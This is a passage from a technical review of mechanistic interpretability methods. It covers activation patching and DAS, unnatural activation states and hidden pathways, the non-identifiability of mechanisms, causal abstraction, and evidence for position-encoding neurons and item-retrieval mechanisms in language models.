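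The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect-object experiment, patching in the residual stream flipped 70% of predictions, and patching in the MLP flipped 4%. Both groups also accept that such directions are common in MLP layers. They disagree about whether these directions are part of the model's mechanism. Makelov and colleagues admit that the layer could contain two real signals that cancel, like the pair of opposed neurons. They think this unlikely, partly because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need to contain such a pair. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure. On either view, the patch doesn't show that the layer supplies the signal in an ordinary run.

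Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching part of a state can have a larger effect than patching the whole. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching components at right angles to each other add up to the effect of patching everything. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the two-number example, patching along one diagonal has an effect of +2, patching along the other has an effect of −2, and patching the whole state has none.

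Training that rewards larger effects favours such parts. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a DAS direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input rather than to produce the largest effect possible. They recommend always reporting the effect of patching the whole state as well. Even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 small is somewhat inflated, with an effect of 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole state.

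### States outside the natural range

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that, given enough pairs of prompts, patching individual neurons will eventually produce unnatural states unless the natural states fill a box aligned with the neuron axes. For example, suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. One prompt produces (1, 0) and another (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's activation from the first prompt into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Mean replacement can also produce unnatural states, because each neuron takes a typical value but the combination may never occur naturally.

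A patch that pushes activations outside their natural range is often harmless. The shift has no effect if the next weight matrix maps it to zero. It is also harmless for many purposes if later layers depend only on a quantity's sign and the patch changes only its size.

An unnatural state risks activating a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a unit receives four numbers, adds the first two and subtracts the last two. It outputs the result if positive and zero otherwise. On natural inputs from classes A and B, the result is never positive. A researcher tries to turn a class B input, (0, 0, 1, 0), into class A by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and the unit outputs 0.5. The network classifies the input as A, as the researcher expected,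 but only because of a unit that no natural input activates.

A patch that seems harmless in the contexts tested can also change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues point out that nobody can test every context.

To reduce this divergence, they add a penalty to DAS training. For each patch, they average natural activations that have the values the patched state should represent, then penalise the patched state's distance from that average. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on the penalty alone reduced a standard measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also transferred better to unfamiliar classes. However, the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and they stress that a smaller divergence does not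 rule out hidden pathways.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into subspaces that are as independent as possible, without optimising for the effect of a patch. If the subspaces are nearly independent, a researcher can combine values from different prompts without creating unnatural states.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural activations identifies the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change normal behaviour. Switching them off showed which patches depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to the natural activations than other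 successful patches, by two common measures. This result is a serious problem for any remedy that relies on distance alone.

When the planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of the successful DAS patches on this task relied mainly on those pathways. This shows that optimisation will use hidden pathways if they are available, but not how often they exist in ordinary models. Liu and Chen also tested unmodified models by restricting later neurons to the range seen in natural runs with the same answer and measuring how much of the answer's lead disappeared. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside that range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% in one setting, subject-verb agreement with DAS barred from the main directions of variation. The low rates are only partly reassuring, because the check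 is unreliable when every neuron stays within its own range and only the combination is unnatural.

### Is the neuron the right unit?

Even when a patch keeps the network in a natural state, neurons may be the wrong parts to patch. A neuron can serve several functions, like the one that responds to both cats and cars, so replacing its activation may disturb more than the behaviour under study. A variable, such as an item's position, can also be spread over many neurons, so that patching any one of them has little effect.

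Researchers therefore often look for other units, such as the learned directions used in DAS or the "features" found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can work as well as these features. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B by ranking the MLP neurons by estimated importance, keeping the top ones and setting the rest to their averages. About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at different tokens separately, preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing those neurons instead of the rest removed nearly all of that preference.

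Part of the improvement over earlier results came from the choice of unit. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, but Arora and colleagues used the activations before *W<sub>out</sub>*, and the circuits became about a hundred times smaller. They suggest that the nonlinear function, which acts on each neuron separately, encourages features to align with individual neurons. The MLP's output has no preferred axes for features to align with.

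Arora and colleagues also found a neuron in layer 23 that seems to help the model name a capital city. On most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", rescaling this neuron alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state. Some neurons clearly have interpretable roles, but a small circuit doesn't imply that each neuron in it has only one role. They note that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

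Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, reached a less favourable result for single coordinates. One of its tasks asks about the colour of an object and offers four answers. The researchers tried to locate the part of the residual stream that represents the position of the correct answer, then patched it to see whether the model would choose the option at a different position. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rates across layers were:

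| Unit patched | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 78% |
| Selected coordinates | 57% |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 56% |
| Whole vector | 49% |

DAS did best on most of the benchmark's tasks, while sparse-autoencoder features were generally no better than ordinary coordinates. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates "neurons", but they tested the residual stream and attention heads rather than MLP neurons, so their results are compatible with those of Arora and colleagues. DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions by training on the patching score itself. A high score alone does not rule out a hidden pathway.

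A variable can be spread over tokens as well as neurons. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B five examples of a task, such as writing words in capitals, followed by a new word. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from activations, could identify the task from the last token of the examples with 100% accuracy. But replacing the residual stream at that token with its average from another task didn't make the model perform the other task at any of the 28 layers. Setting the activation to zero at a middle layer didn't reduce the model's accuracy either.

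When Cheng and Zhang replaced the activations at all the example tokens in layer 8, the model switched tasks in up to 96% of cases. Replacing only the tokens of the example answers worked almost as well, at 94%. These figures come from one favourable pair of tasks, capitalising a word and repeating it. Across all 56 combinations, the average for the answer tokens was 16.7%. Adding a full stop to the capitalised answers prevented any transfer, which suggests that the activations carried the format of the answer more than the task.

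The experiment shows that a patch at one token can have no effect even where a probe reads the information perfectly, because other tokens can carry it too. The mean replacement of the twenty neurons avoids part of this problem by changing them at every token, but other neurons could still carry copies of the information. Because the experiment patched whole residual-stream vectors, it doesn't show that single neurons are too small a unit.

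## Why one effect fits several mechanisms

If the experiment on the twenty neurons passes every check (the patched states are natural, neurons are the right unit, and patching random neurons does almost nothing), then the twenty neurons causally matter for naming the third word. Position encoding, attention modulation, working-memory disruption and confidence calibration all remain possible explanations, because replacing the activations would shrink the lead of "coat" under any of them.

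Bayes' rule makes this precise. For two candidate mechanisms *A* and *B* and an experimental result *E*,

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both mechanisms make a fall to 0.6 logits equally likely, the first factor on the right is 1, so the result doesn't change their relative odds. It is still evidence that the neurons do something.

Repeating the patch on ten thousand lists would give a more precise estimate of the fall, but all four mechanisms would still predict it. This problem is *non-identifiability*, in which several incompatible explanations fit the system equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes it from estimation error, which includes variation between datasets.

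### Two patterns of error

The logit difference compares "coat" only with the best wrong word, so the probabilities of all seven words contain more information. The table gives two invented outcomes of the patch, counting only the seven words and assuming that the six wrong ones are equally likely in the ordinary run.

| Word | Ordinary run | Patched, errors on neighbours | Patched, even errors |
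|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| river | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| **coat** | **0.77** | **0.29** | **0.23** |
| spoon | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| tiger | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| brick | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| apple | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

In both patched runs "coat" is about 1.8 times as likely as its strongest rival, which is a lead of 0.6 logits.

Errors on the neighbouring words could come from a blurred position code, in which the signal for third place resembles the signals for second and fourth, or from attention that has spread from "coat" to the words beside it. Errors spread evenly across the other words could come from lost content, since a degraded record of "coat" makes "river" no more likely than "apple", or from lowered confidence, which narrows the gap between "coat" and every other word.

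The full set of probabilities can therefore favour one pair of candidates over the other, but it may not distinguish the two candidates within a pair. For position and attention, suppose the position signal has strength 2 in the query and strength 2 in the key at "coat", which adds 2 × 2 = 4 to that token's attention score. If the neurons write the position signal into the keys, a patch that halves it reduces the contribution to 2 × 1 = 2. If the neurons adjust the query instead, halving their signal gives 1 × 2 = 2. The same holds at every other word, so the attention weights and outputs are identical under both mechanisms.

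Weakening the content a head copies and lowering the model's confidence can also produce the same effect. Suppose a head copies "coat" to the last token, which adds 3.0 to the logit for "coat" and nothing to the logits for the wrong words. A patch that weakens the stored word to a fifth of its strength reduces the lead of "coat" to 0.6. A patch that makes the model divide every logit by five also reduces it to 0.6.

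The pattern of errors is only weak evidence for a particular mechanism. Attention that spreads over the whole list would produce evenly spread errors, and lost content could produce errors on neighbouring words if the records of adjacent words overlap. The researcher would also have to shuffle the lists, since "river" might become a more likely answer only because it is a common word.

More than one of the candidate mechanisms can also be true at once. "Position encoding" describes the information that the neurons carry, and "attention modulation" describes a route through which information can affect the answer. If the neurons mark "coat" as third and a later head uses that mark to find it, both descriptions are correct, so evidence that the patch shifts attention doesn't count against a position code. A fall in confidence is even less specific, since losing the position or the word would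 also reduce the model's margin. The claims that compete are narrower, for example that the neurons supply the position in the keys, or that they supply the requested position in the query.

### Causal relevance and causal role

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's *causal relevance* from its *causal role*. A component is causally relevant if intervening on it affects the behaviour, which is roughly what causal importance means. Its causal role is what it does in the computation. They argue that the same effect can be consistent with several roles, and their main example comes from research on songbirds.

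Adult zebra finches sing a learned song with a fixed sequence of syllables. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues injected a drug that silences neurons into a brain area called Nif. The birds still sang, but their songs resembled the unstructured sounds of young birds that are starting to learn. When the researchers permanently destroyed Nif in other birds, the songs were close to normal once singing resumed two days later. The birds had not sung in between, so practice could not explain the recovery. This is evidence against the idea that Nif stores or produces the song, which the drug result alone might suggest.

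Nif sends excitatory signals to another area, HVC, which researchers believe generates the timing of the song. Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped at once, then recovered over several hours, and by the second day the song had returned to its earlier form. The sudden loss of input had disrupted HVC's function, and that disruption had impaired the song.

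Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, describe an area like Nif as *permissive*. The behaviour depends on its activity at the time, but the area doesn't supply essential information. An *instructive* area does supply it. To tell the two apart, they silenced the primary visual cortex of mice in three stages, while the mice tried to detect faint patterns:

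1. They silenced the area on a third of trials, and the mice detected the patterns much less well on those trials.
2. They silenced it throughout each session for six days, and performance largely recovered.
3. They returned to silencing it on a third of trials, and the deficit came back.

If the visual cortex had been permissive, the downstream areas that had adjusted to its absence should have functioned in the third stage. Quintana and colleagues conclude that it is instructive, and that other areas can take over when it is unavailable.

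The distinction still applies to a language model with fixed weights, although this experiment has no direct counterpart there because the model can't adjust over several days. The twelve neurons that Yavuz set to zero on questions about capital cities look permissive, because they supplied a nearly constant signal. Mean replacement preserves such a signal, but "coat" could still have lost some of its lead because the replacement removed a permissive signal that varies between tokens, such as one that marks that a list is present.

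Even if a part performs its own operation, the behaviour disrupted by removing it may be a poor guide to that operation. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, an early computer chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip, removed one transistor at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting.

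Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but they implement simple operations such as addition, which aren't specific to any game, so it would be wrong to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Naming the third word also involves several operations, since the model has to interpret the request, find the word, copy it and rank it above the others. We can't tell from an effect on the final answer which of these operations the neurons take part in.

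Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what operation they think a component performs before they run the experiment. They can then predict where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same.

### How many explanations fit one network

Even a thorough analysis may not narrow the four candidates to one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability are enough to single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check candidate explanations exhaustively or nearly so. Their first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

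They searched for explanations in two ways. The first started by locating the computation. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for every way to interpret the neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with the activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

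The second search began with an algorithm, a particular combination of logic gates that computes XOR. The researchers looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect only if swapping those neurons' values between inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

When they repeated the study with hidden layers of two to five neurons, the number of explanations grew rapidly:

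| Search | Median, two neurons per layer | Median, five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Location first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the algorithm-first search, and none had exactly one explanation in the location-first search. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

Some features of the design make such high counts likely. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four inputs, so there are few chances to rule out a wrong explanation. A circuit also counted as perfect if it could compute XOR on its own, even if the intact network didn't rely on it. Spare capacity seems to matter too. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although the decline was not significant beyond four gates. They also found 3,209 valid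 circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. These results don't provide an estimate of the number of explanations in language models, which are much larger but also perform far more tasks.

Yavuz examined this question in pretrained language models from three families by testing every subset of specific groups of neurons. Alternative sets of neurons were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. These results are more encouraging than those from the toy networks, but the experiment only tests whether a particular set of neurons is unique, and a unique set could still have several possible roles.

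Different explanations might describe the same mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) checked this for circuits produced by different but defensible choices of analysis. The circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so at least in that case the explanations did disagree about the mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues see two reasonable responses. One is to accept several explanations as long as each is useful for predicting or controlling the model. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but give the same predictions. The other is to adopt stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

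*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that a network has a unique underlying explanation, given by the computations it performs. On this view, an explanation must reproduce the model's outputs, and its intermediate steps must match the model's activations layer by layer. If this is right, the XOR study found many explanations because its criteria were weak, not because the network has many mechanisms. A researcher would still need a way to test the intermediate steps.

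### Testing the intermediate steps

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express the central condition as

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here *L* is the network and *H* is the algorithm. The map τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates each intervention *i* on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. Under the condition, intervening on the network and then translating its state must give the same result as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. A researcher must therefore specify the algorithm's variables, where the network represents them, and what should happen when their values change.

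For example, Geiger and colleagues describe two circuits that solve the same task. The input is two pairs of symbols, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. The first circuit checks each pair separately, then compares the two results. The second computes the answer directly from all four symbols. It also has a unit that records whether the first pair matches, but that unit has no effect on the output.

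The circuits give the same output on every input, and both contain a unit that records whether the first pair matches. A probe would read this information equally well from either, but patching distinguishes them. On the input AA BB, both output "yes". If we replace the first-pair unit's value with its value from AC BB, where the first pair doesn't match, the first circuit's output changes to "no" and the second's remains "yes".

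*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) applies this approach to language models that retrieve an item from one of several groups in a prompt. It describes three possible mechanisms, each with a single intermediate variable. In the *positional* mechanism, the variable is the group's place in the sequence. For example, if the model retrieves "tea" from the fourth group, changing the variable from 4 to 2 should make it retrieve "jam" from the second. In the *lexical* mechanism, the model retrieves the item from whichever group contains the word in the question. In the *reflexive* mechanism, the variable points directly to the item, so the mechanism fails if the variable is patched into a prompt that doesn't contain that item. The same patch should produce different answers under different mechanisms, so the model's answer can rule some of them out.

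Internal evidence can distinguish between algorithms that give similar accuracy. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. Four sort the list and two rely on counting. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate, and scored pairs of networks from 0 to 1 by how similar their internal representations were. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting.

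Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models solve the indirect-object task with different circuits. The same test separated the two families on this task, with an average score of 0.13 between families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The method can indicate that two models work differently, but it doesn't identify the algorithm either one uses.

### When any algorithm fits

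Causal abstraction also has a problem with multiple explanations. To patch a variable spread over many neurons, researchers often transform a layer's activations, swap part of the transformed vector, and then reverse the transformation. DAS, which searches for effective directions, uses a linear transformation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible one.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the transformation, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The proof makes four further assumptions:

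- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- For each possible output, every layer has some state that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, a complex enough transformation can identify the inputs from the activations, compute the output the algorithm would give, and select a state that produces that output. The transformation then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

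Sutter and colleagues also found this problem in experiments. They trained nonlinear transformations on the indirect-object task and measured how often a swap produced the answer that a chosen algorithm predicted. The score reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear transformations came close to a perfect score only on a fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This fits the common assumption that models represent variables linearly, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear transformations on that basis.

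Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. They treat the unrestricted definition as a minimal account of what it means to implement an algorithm, and argue that a good explanation must also predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, a child who judges pairs of shapes and faces by comparing the two relations should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A mapping that works only on the examples used to find it doesn't support such predictions.

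The nonlinear transformations scored low when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on another. Testing on new inputs can therefore reveal that a mapping has only learned its training examples. But it can't guarantee that an explanation is unique, because two algorithms may agree on every input a researcher tries.

Patching twenty neurons chosen in advance involves no learned transformation, so the theorem does not directly threaten that experiment. A greater risk is that the list of candidate mechanisms is incomplete. *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace, 2025) discusses this problem in research on the dentate gyrus, a brain region involved in memory. After mice explored one place, researchers shocked them in another while reactivating dentate gyrus cells that had been active in the first. The mice later froze in the first place,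 where they had never been shocked, and the researchers concluded that the cells store memories.

Mace counts at least six functions that fit the result. The cells might store the whole memory or part of it, act as an index to a memory stored elsewhere, keep similar memories distinct, complete a memory from partial information, or help another area do one of these things. Storage and indexing are incompatible explanations, but the mice would freeze under either one.

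Later experiments could test some of these possibilities. One group silenced the dentate gyrus either while mice learned to fear a place or when they returned to it. The mice needed the area to form the memory, but could still recall it when the area was silenced on the return visit. Mace favours eliminating possible functions this way, but notes that researchers can compare only a few at a time and have to choose them somewhat arbitrarily. For the twenty neurons, ruling out three of the four candidates would establish the fourth only if no other mechanism could produce the same results.

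## Neurons that encode position

If the twenty neurons encode position, their activations depend on a word's place in the list rather than on the word itself. "Fork" or "whale" in third place would produce much the same pattern as "coat". Later parts of the model, most likely attention heads, must also use that pattern to select the third word.

"Position" can mean several things. In "lamp, river, coat", the third word is the fifth token, because the commas count too. If an introduction comes before the list, "coat" might be the fiftieth token and still be the third word of the list. A neuron that responds to the fifth token would respond to "coat" in one prompt and to a comma in another. The first position neurons found in language models track the token count. More recent work has found codes for other kinds of position, such as the number of characters in a line or the order of facts in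 a prompt.

### Neurons that track the token count

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. An OPT neuron's activation is either positive or exactly zero, so they could simply record how often each neuron was active at each of 2,048 token positions. They did this for Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code, then calculated the mutual information between a neuron's activity and the token's position:

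$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

Here *T* is the number of positions, *f<sub>p</sub>* is how often the neuron is active at position *p*, and *f* is how often it is active overall. A neuron active half the time at every position scores 0. A neuron always active in the first half of the text and never in the second scores log 2, the highest possible value. Voita and colleagues kept neurons that scored above 0.05, a threshold low enough to include some that also respond to content.

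The clearest position neurons were active in certain ranges of positions, regardless of what the text said. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switched on and off at regular intervals, each slightly out of step with the others. Together they covered every position, and none was redundant. Larger models had no such alternating neurons and relied on less precise ones, such as neurons active only near the start of a text.

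Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues used the same measure in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) and found that position neurons were concentrated in the first three layers of GPT-2 models. They considered this potentially surprising because GPT-2 already adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream before the first layer. Neither study changed the activations of position neurons to see whether the output depended on them.

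These results may not carry over to newer models. OPT and GPT-2 both add a position vector before the first layer, but most recent models use rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the match between them depends on the distance between the two tokens. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) compares the damage from removing the position vector from a model's activations with the damage from removing random vectors of the same length. Removing the position vector does consistently more damage in a model with position vectors alone, but in a model that also uses RoPE, the difference disappears after the second layer.

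RoPE models still contain some information about absolute position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports a trace of it in the attention heads of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. After accounting for the distance between tokens, absolute position explained a further 5% of the variation in the most affected heads in Llama, 11% in Qwen and 24% in Mistral. In Llama, the average effect was about the same on random tokens as on ordinary text. Letting tokens attend in both directions reduced the effect to between 9% and 35% of its original size, so most of it comes from the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

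### A position code that the model uses

The most detailed evidence that a model uses a position code comes from Anthropic. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, because the input doesn't state the count and tokens vary in length. It also has to compare that estimate with the width of earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit.

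Ten features found with a learned dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder, track the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. The averages of the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of its variation.

Two experiments tested whether the model uses these directions. Setting them to zero had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Then Gurnee and colleagues took a line of 42 characters with too little room for the next word, "aluminum", and changed the count the model represented:

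$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

where *μ<sub>c</sub>* is the average activation for a count of *c*. Changing *c* changed whether the model broke the line, even when they patched only the six directions. Later attention heads compare the count with the line width, so the study identifies both the code and the parts that read it.

However, attention heads build most of this code. Five heads in the first layer are enough to predict the count with an *R*² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97. A model can therefore represent position without dedicated MLP neurons, so failing to find such neurons doesn't rule out a positional mechanism.

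A search can also fail because researchers look for the wrong quantity. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and patching but made little progress, partly because they hadn't separated the character count from the line width. Similarly, someone who searched the seven-word prompt for a code that counts tokens could miss one that counts words.

A small transformer trained to break lines developed its code for the character count and its use of that code together. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that removing the directions for the count has no effect early in training but does more and more damage as the code forms.

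### Why sensitivity to position is not use

A neuron's activation can vary with position without affecting the answer. The same is true of directions in the residual stream, as an experiment in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) illustrates. Bassi and Tomar trained probes on three open models to identify which column of a table a token was in. The best probes were more than 98% accurate. When they patched three directions with values from a token in a different column, probe accuracy fell sharply, while patching random directions had almost no effect. The same held for their other tasks. But they measured the probe's output, not the model's, and they say this doesn't establish "behavioral causality".

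Even when a position signal affects the output, its influence can be weak. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, asked language models to write multiple-choice questions. A probe could predict better than chance which option would be correct, using the model's activations on the question before it had written the options. They then took 200 questions from Llama-3.2-3B with "A" as the correct option and added a vector to the model's activations to try to move the correct option to "B". The most effective version worked in just over 22% of cases.

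The opposite mistake is to infer that a model encodes position because its accuracy varies with position. Language models often retrieve information better from the beginning and end of a prompt than from the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found a similar pattern in networks with random weights. The first and last tokens had far more influence on the final state than those in between, and removing RoPE made almost no difference. Chowdhury attributes this to the many routes by which early tokens can reach the output, since every later token can attend to them, and to the last token's direct route through the residual stream. A model might therefore find "lamp" and "apple" more easily than "spoon" without having learned to represent their positions.

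### The shifted-position test

Patching can distinguish a position code from damage to the model's computation. If the neurons encode a position, replacing their values with those for another position should change the model's answer to the item at that position. Damage might make the model less certain or cause errors, but it shouldn't favour that item.

Suppose a second prompt lists seven different words, "chair, moon, glove, piano, rabbit, nail, bread", and asks for the fifth. A researcher copies the twenty neurons' activations at the last token of this prompt into the run that asks for the third word of the original list.

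| What the neurons carry at the last token | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| the requested place | "tiger", the fifth word of the original list |
| the word the model has retrieved | "rabbit", the fifth word of the other list |
| neither, so the patch only does damage | "coat" with a smaller lead, or errors that don't favour "tiger" |

The two lists need to contain different words, because if both prompts used the original list, the predicted answer would be "tiger" whether the neurons carried the place or the word. The researcher should also test many pairs of places, since a damaged model might tend to choose a particular position. As controls, the researcher can patch random neurons from the same layers and, separately, copy the twenty neurons from a prompt that also asks for the third word. Neither should make the model answer "tiger".

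What a patch tests also depends on its location. A patch at the last token tests whether the neurons encode which position was requested. To test whether they label the words in the list, the researcher would exchange their activations at "coat" and "tiger". If the labels move with the activations, a model asked for the third word should answer "tiger". A researcher can use these two patches to distinguish the two roles, which isn't possible by halving the position signal.

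Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, ran a test of this kind on lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." Zhou recorded how the last token's residual stream changed when the question switched from one fact to another, and averaged the change over many lists. Adding this average to a run on a new list, with different names and foods, should move the answer to the fact at the corresponding place. Zhou also tried replacing the whole state at the last token with one from another list. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model gave the answer at the new place, for lists of four facts:

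| What Zhou changed at the last token | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added the average change between places | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Added a random vector of the same length | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% |
| Copied the state from a question about the new place | 80.9% | 72.0% | 51.3% |
| Copied the state from a question about the original place | 1.7% | 13.9% | 6.1% |

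Damage can't easily explain these results, because random vectors of the same length almost never produced the predicted answer. But the average change often failed to produce it too, especially in Llama. When Zhou instead used the state from a question about the new place in the same list, Llama gave the predicted answer 91.9% of the time, so the average change captures only part of how the state changes with the question.

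Zhou also tested whether the model tracks the order of facts or the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. On such lists, a vector chosen by the order of facts changed Qwen's answer as predicted in 65.3% of cases, while a vector chosen by the order of names never did. The model seems to count facts rather than names or tokens.

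Other experiments move the item rather than the request. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example "The economists stopped the polite tourists". The intervention subtracts the representation of "polite" as describing the object and adds its representation as describing the subject. The model, GPT-OSS, should then behave as if the economists were polite. Across 31 types of intervention in arithmetic, logic, coding and language, the model behaved as predicted 90% of the time on average. Swapping two numbers in an arithmetic expression worked 98% of the time.

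These experiments give much better evidence of a position code than activity patterns do, but they don't identify particular neurons as its source. Zhou, for example, changed the whole residual stream at a token. To show that the twenty neurons carry the position code, a researcher would have to patch only those neurons and find that the answer still changes.

### Three ways to find an item

A model can often find an item without using its position. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger used pairs of prompts to separate positional retrieval from the lexical and reflexive alternatives. In their main example, the two prompts are:

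| Place | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

They ran the model on the original prompt but replaced the last token's residual stream with its value from the counterfactual prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. What happens next depends on what that state contains:

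- **Positional retrieval** predicts "jam". Ann is in second place in the counterfactual prompt, and the second item in the original is "jam".
- **Lexical retrieval** predicts "ale". The state contains the name "Ann", and Ann loves ale in the original.
- **Reflexive retrieval** predicts "pie". The state contains a pointer to the token "pie", which also appears in the original.

If the patch has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

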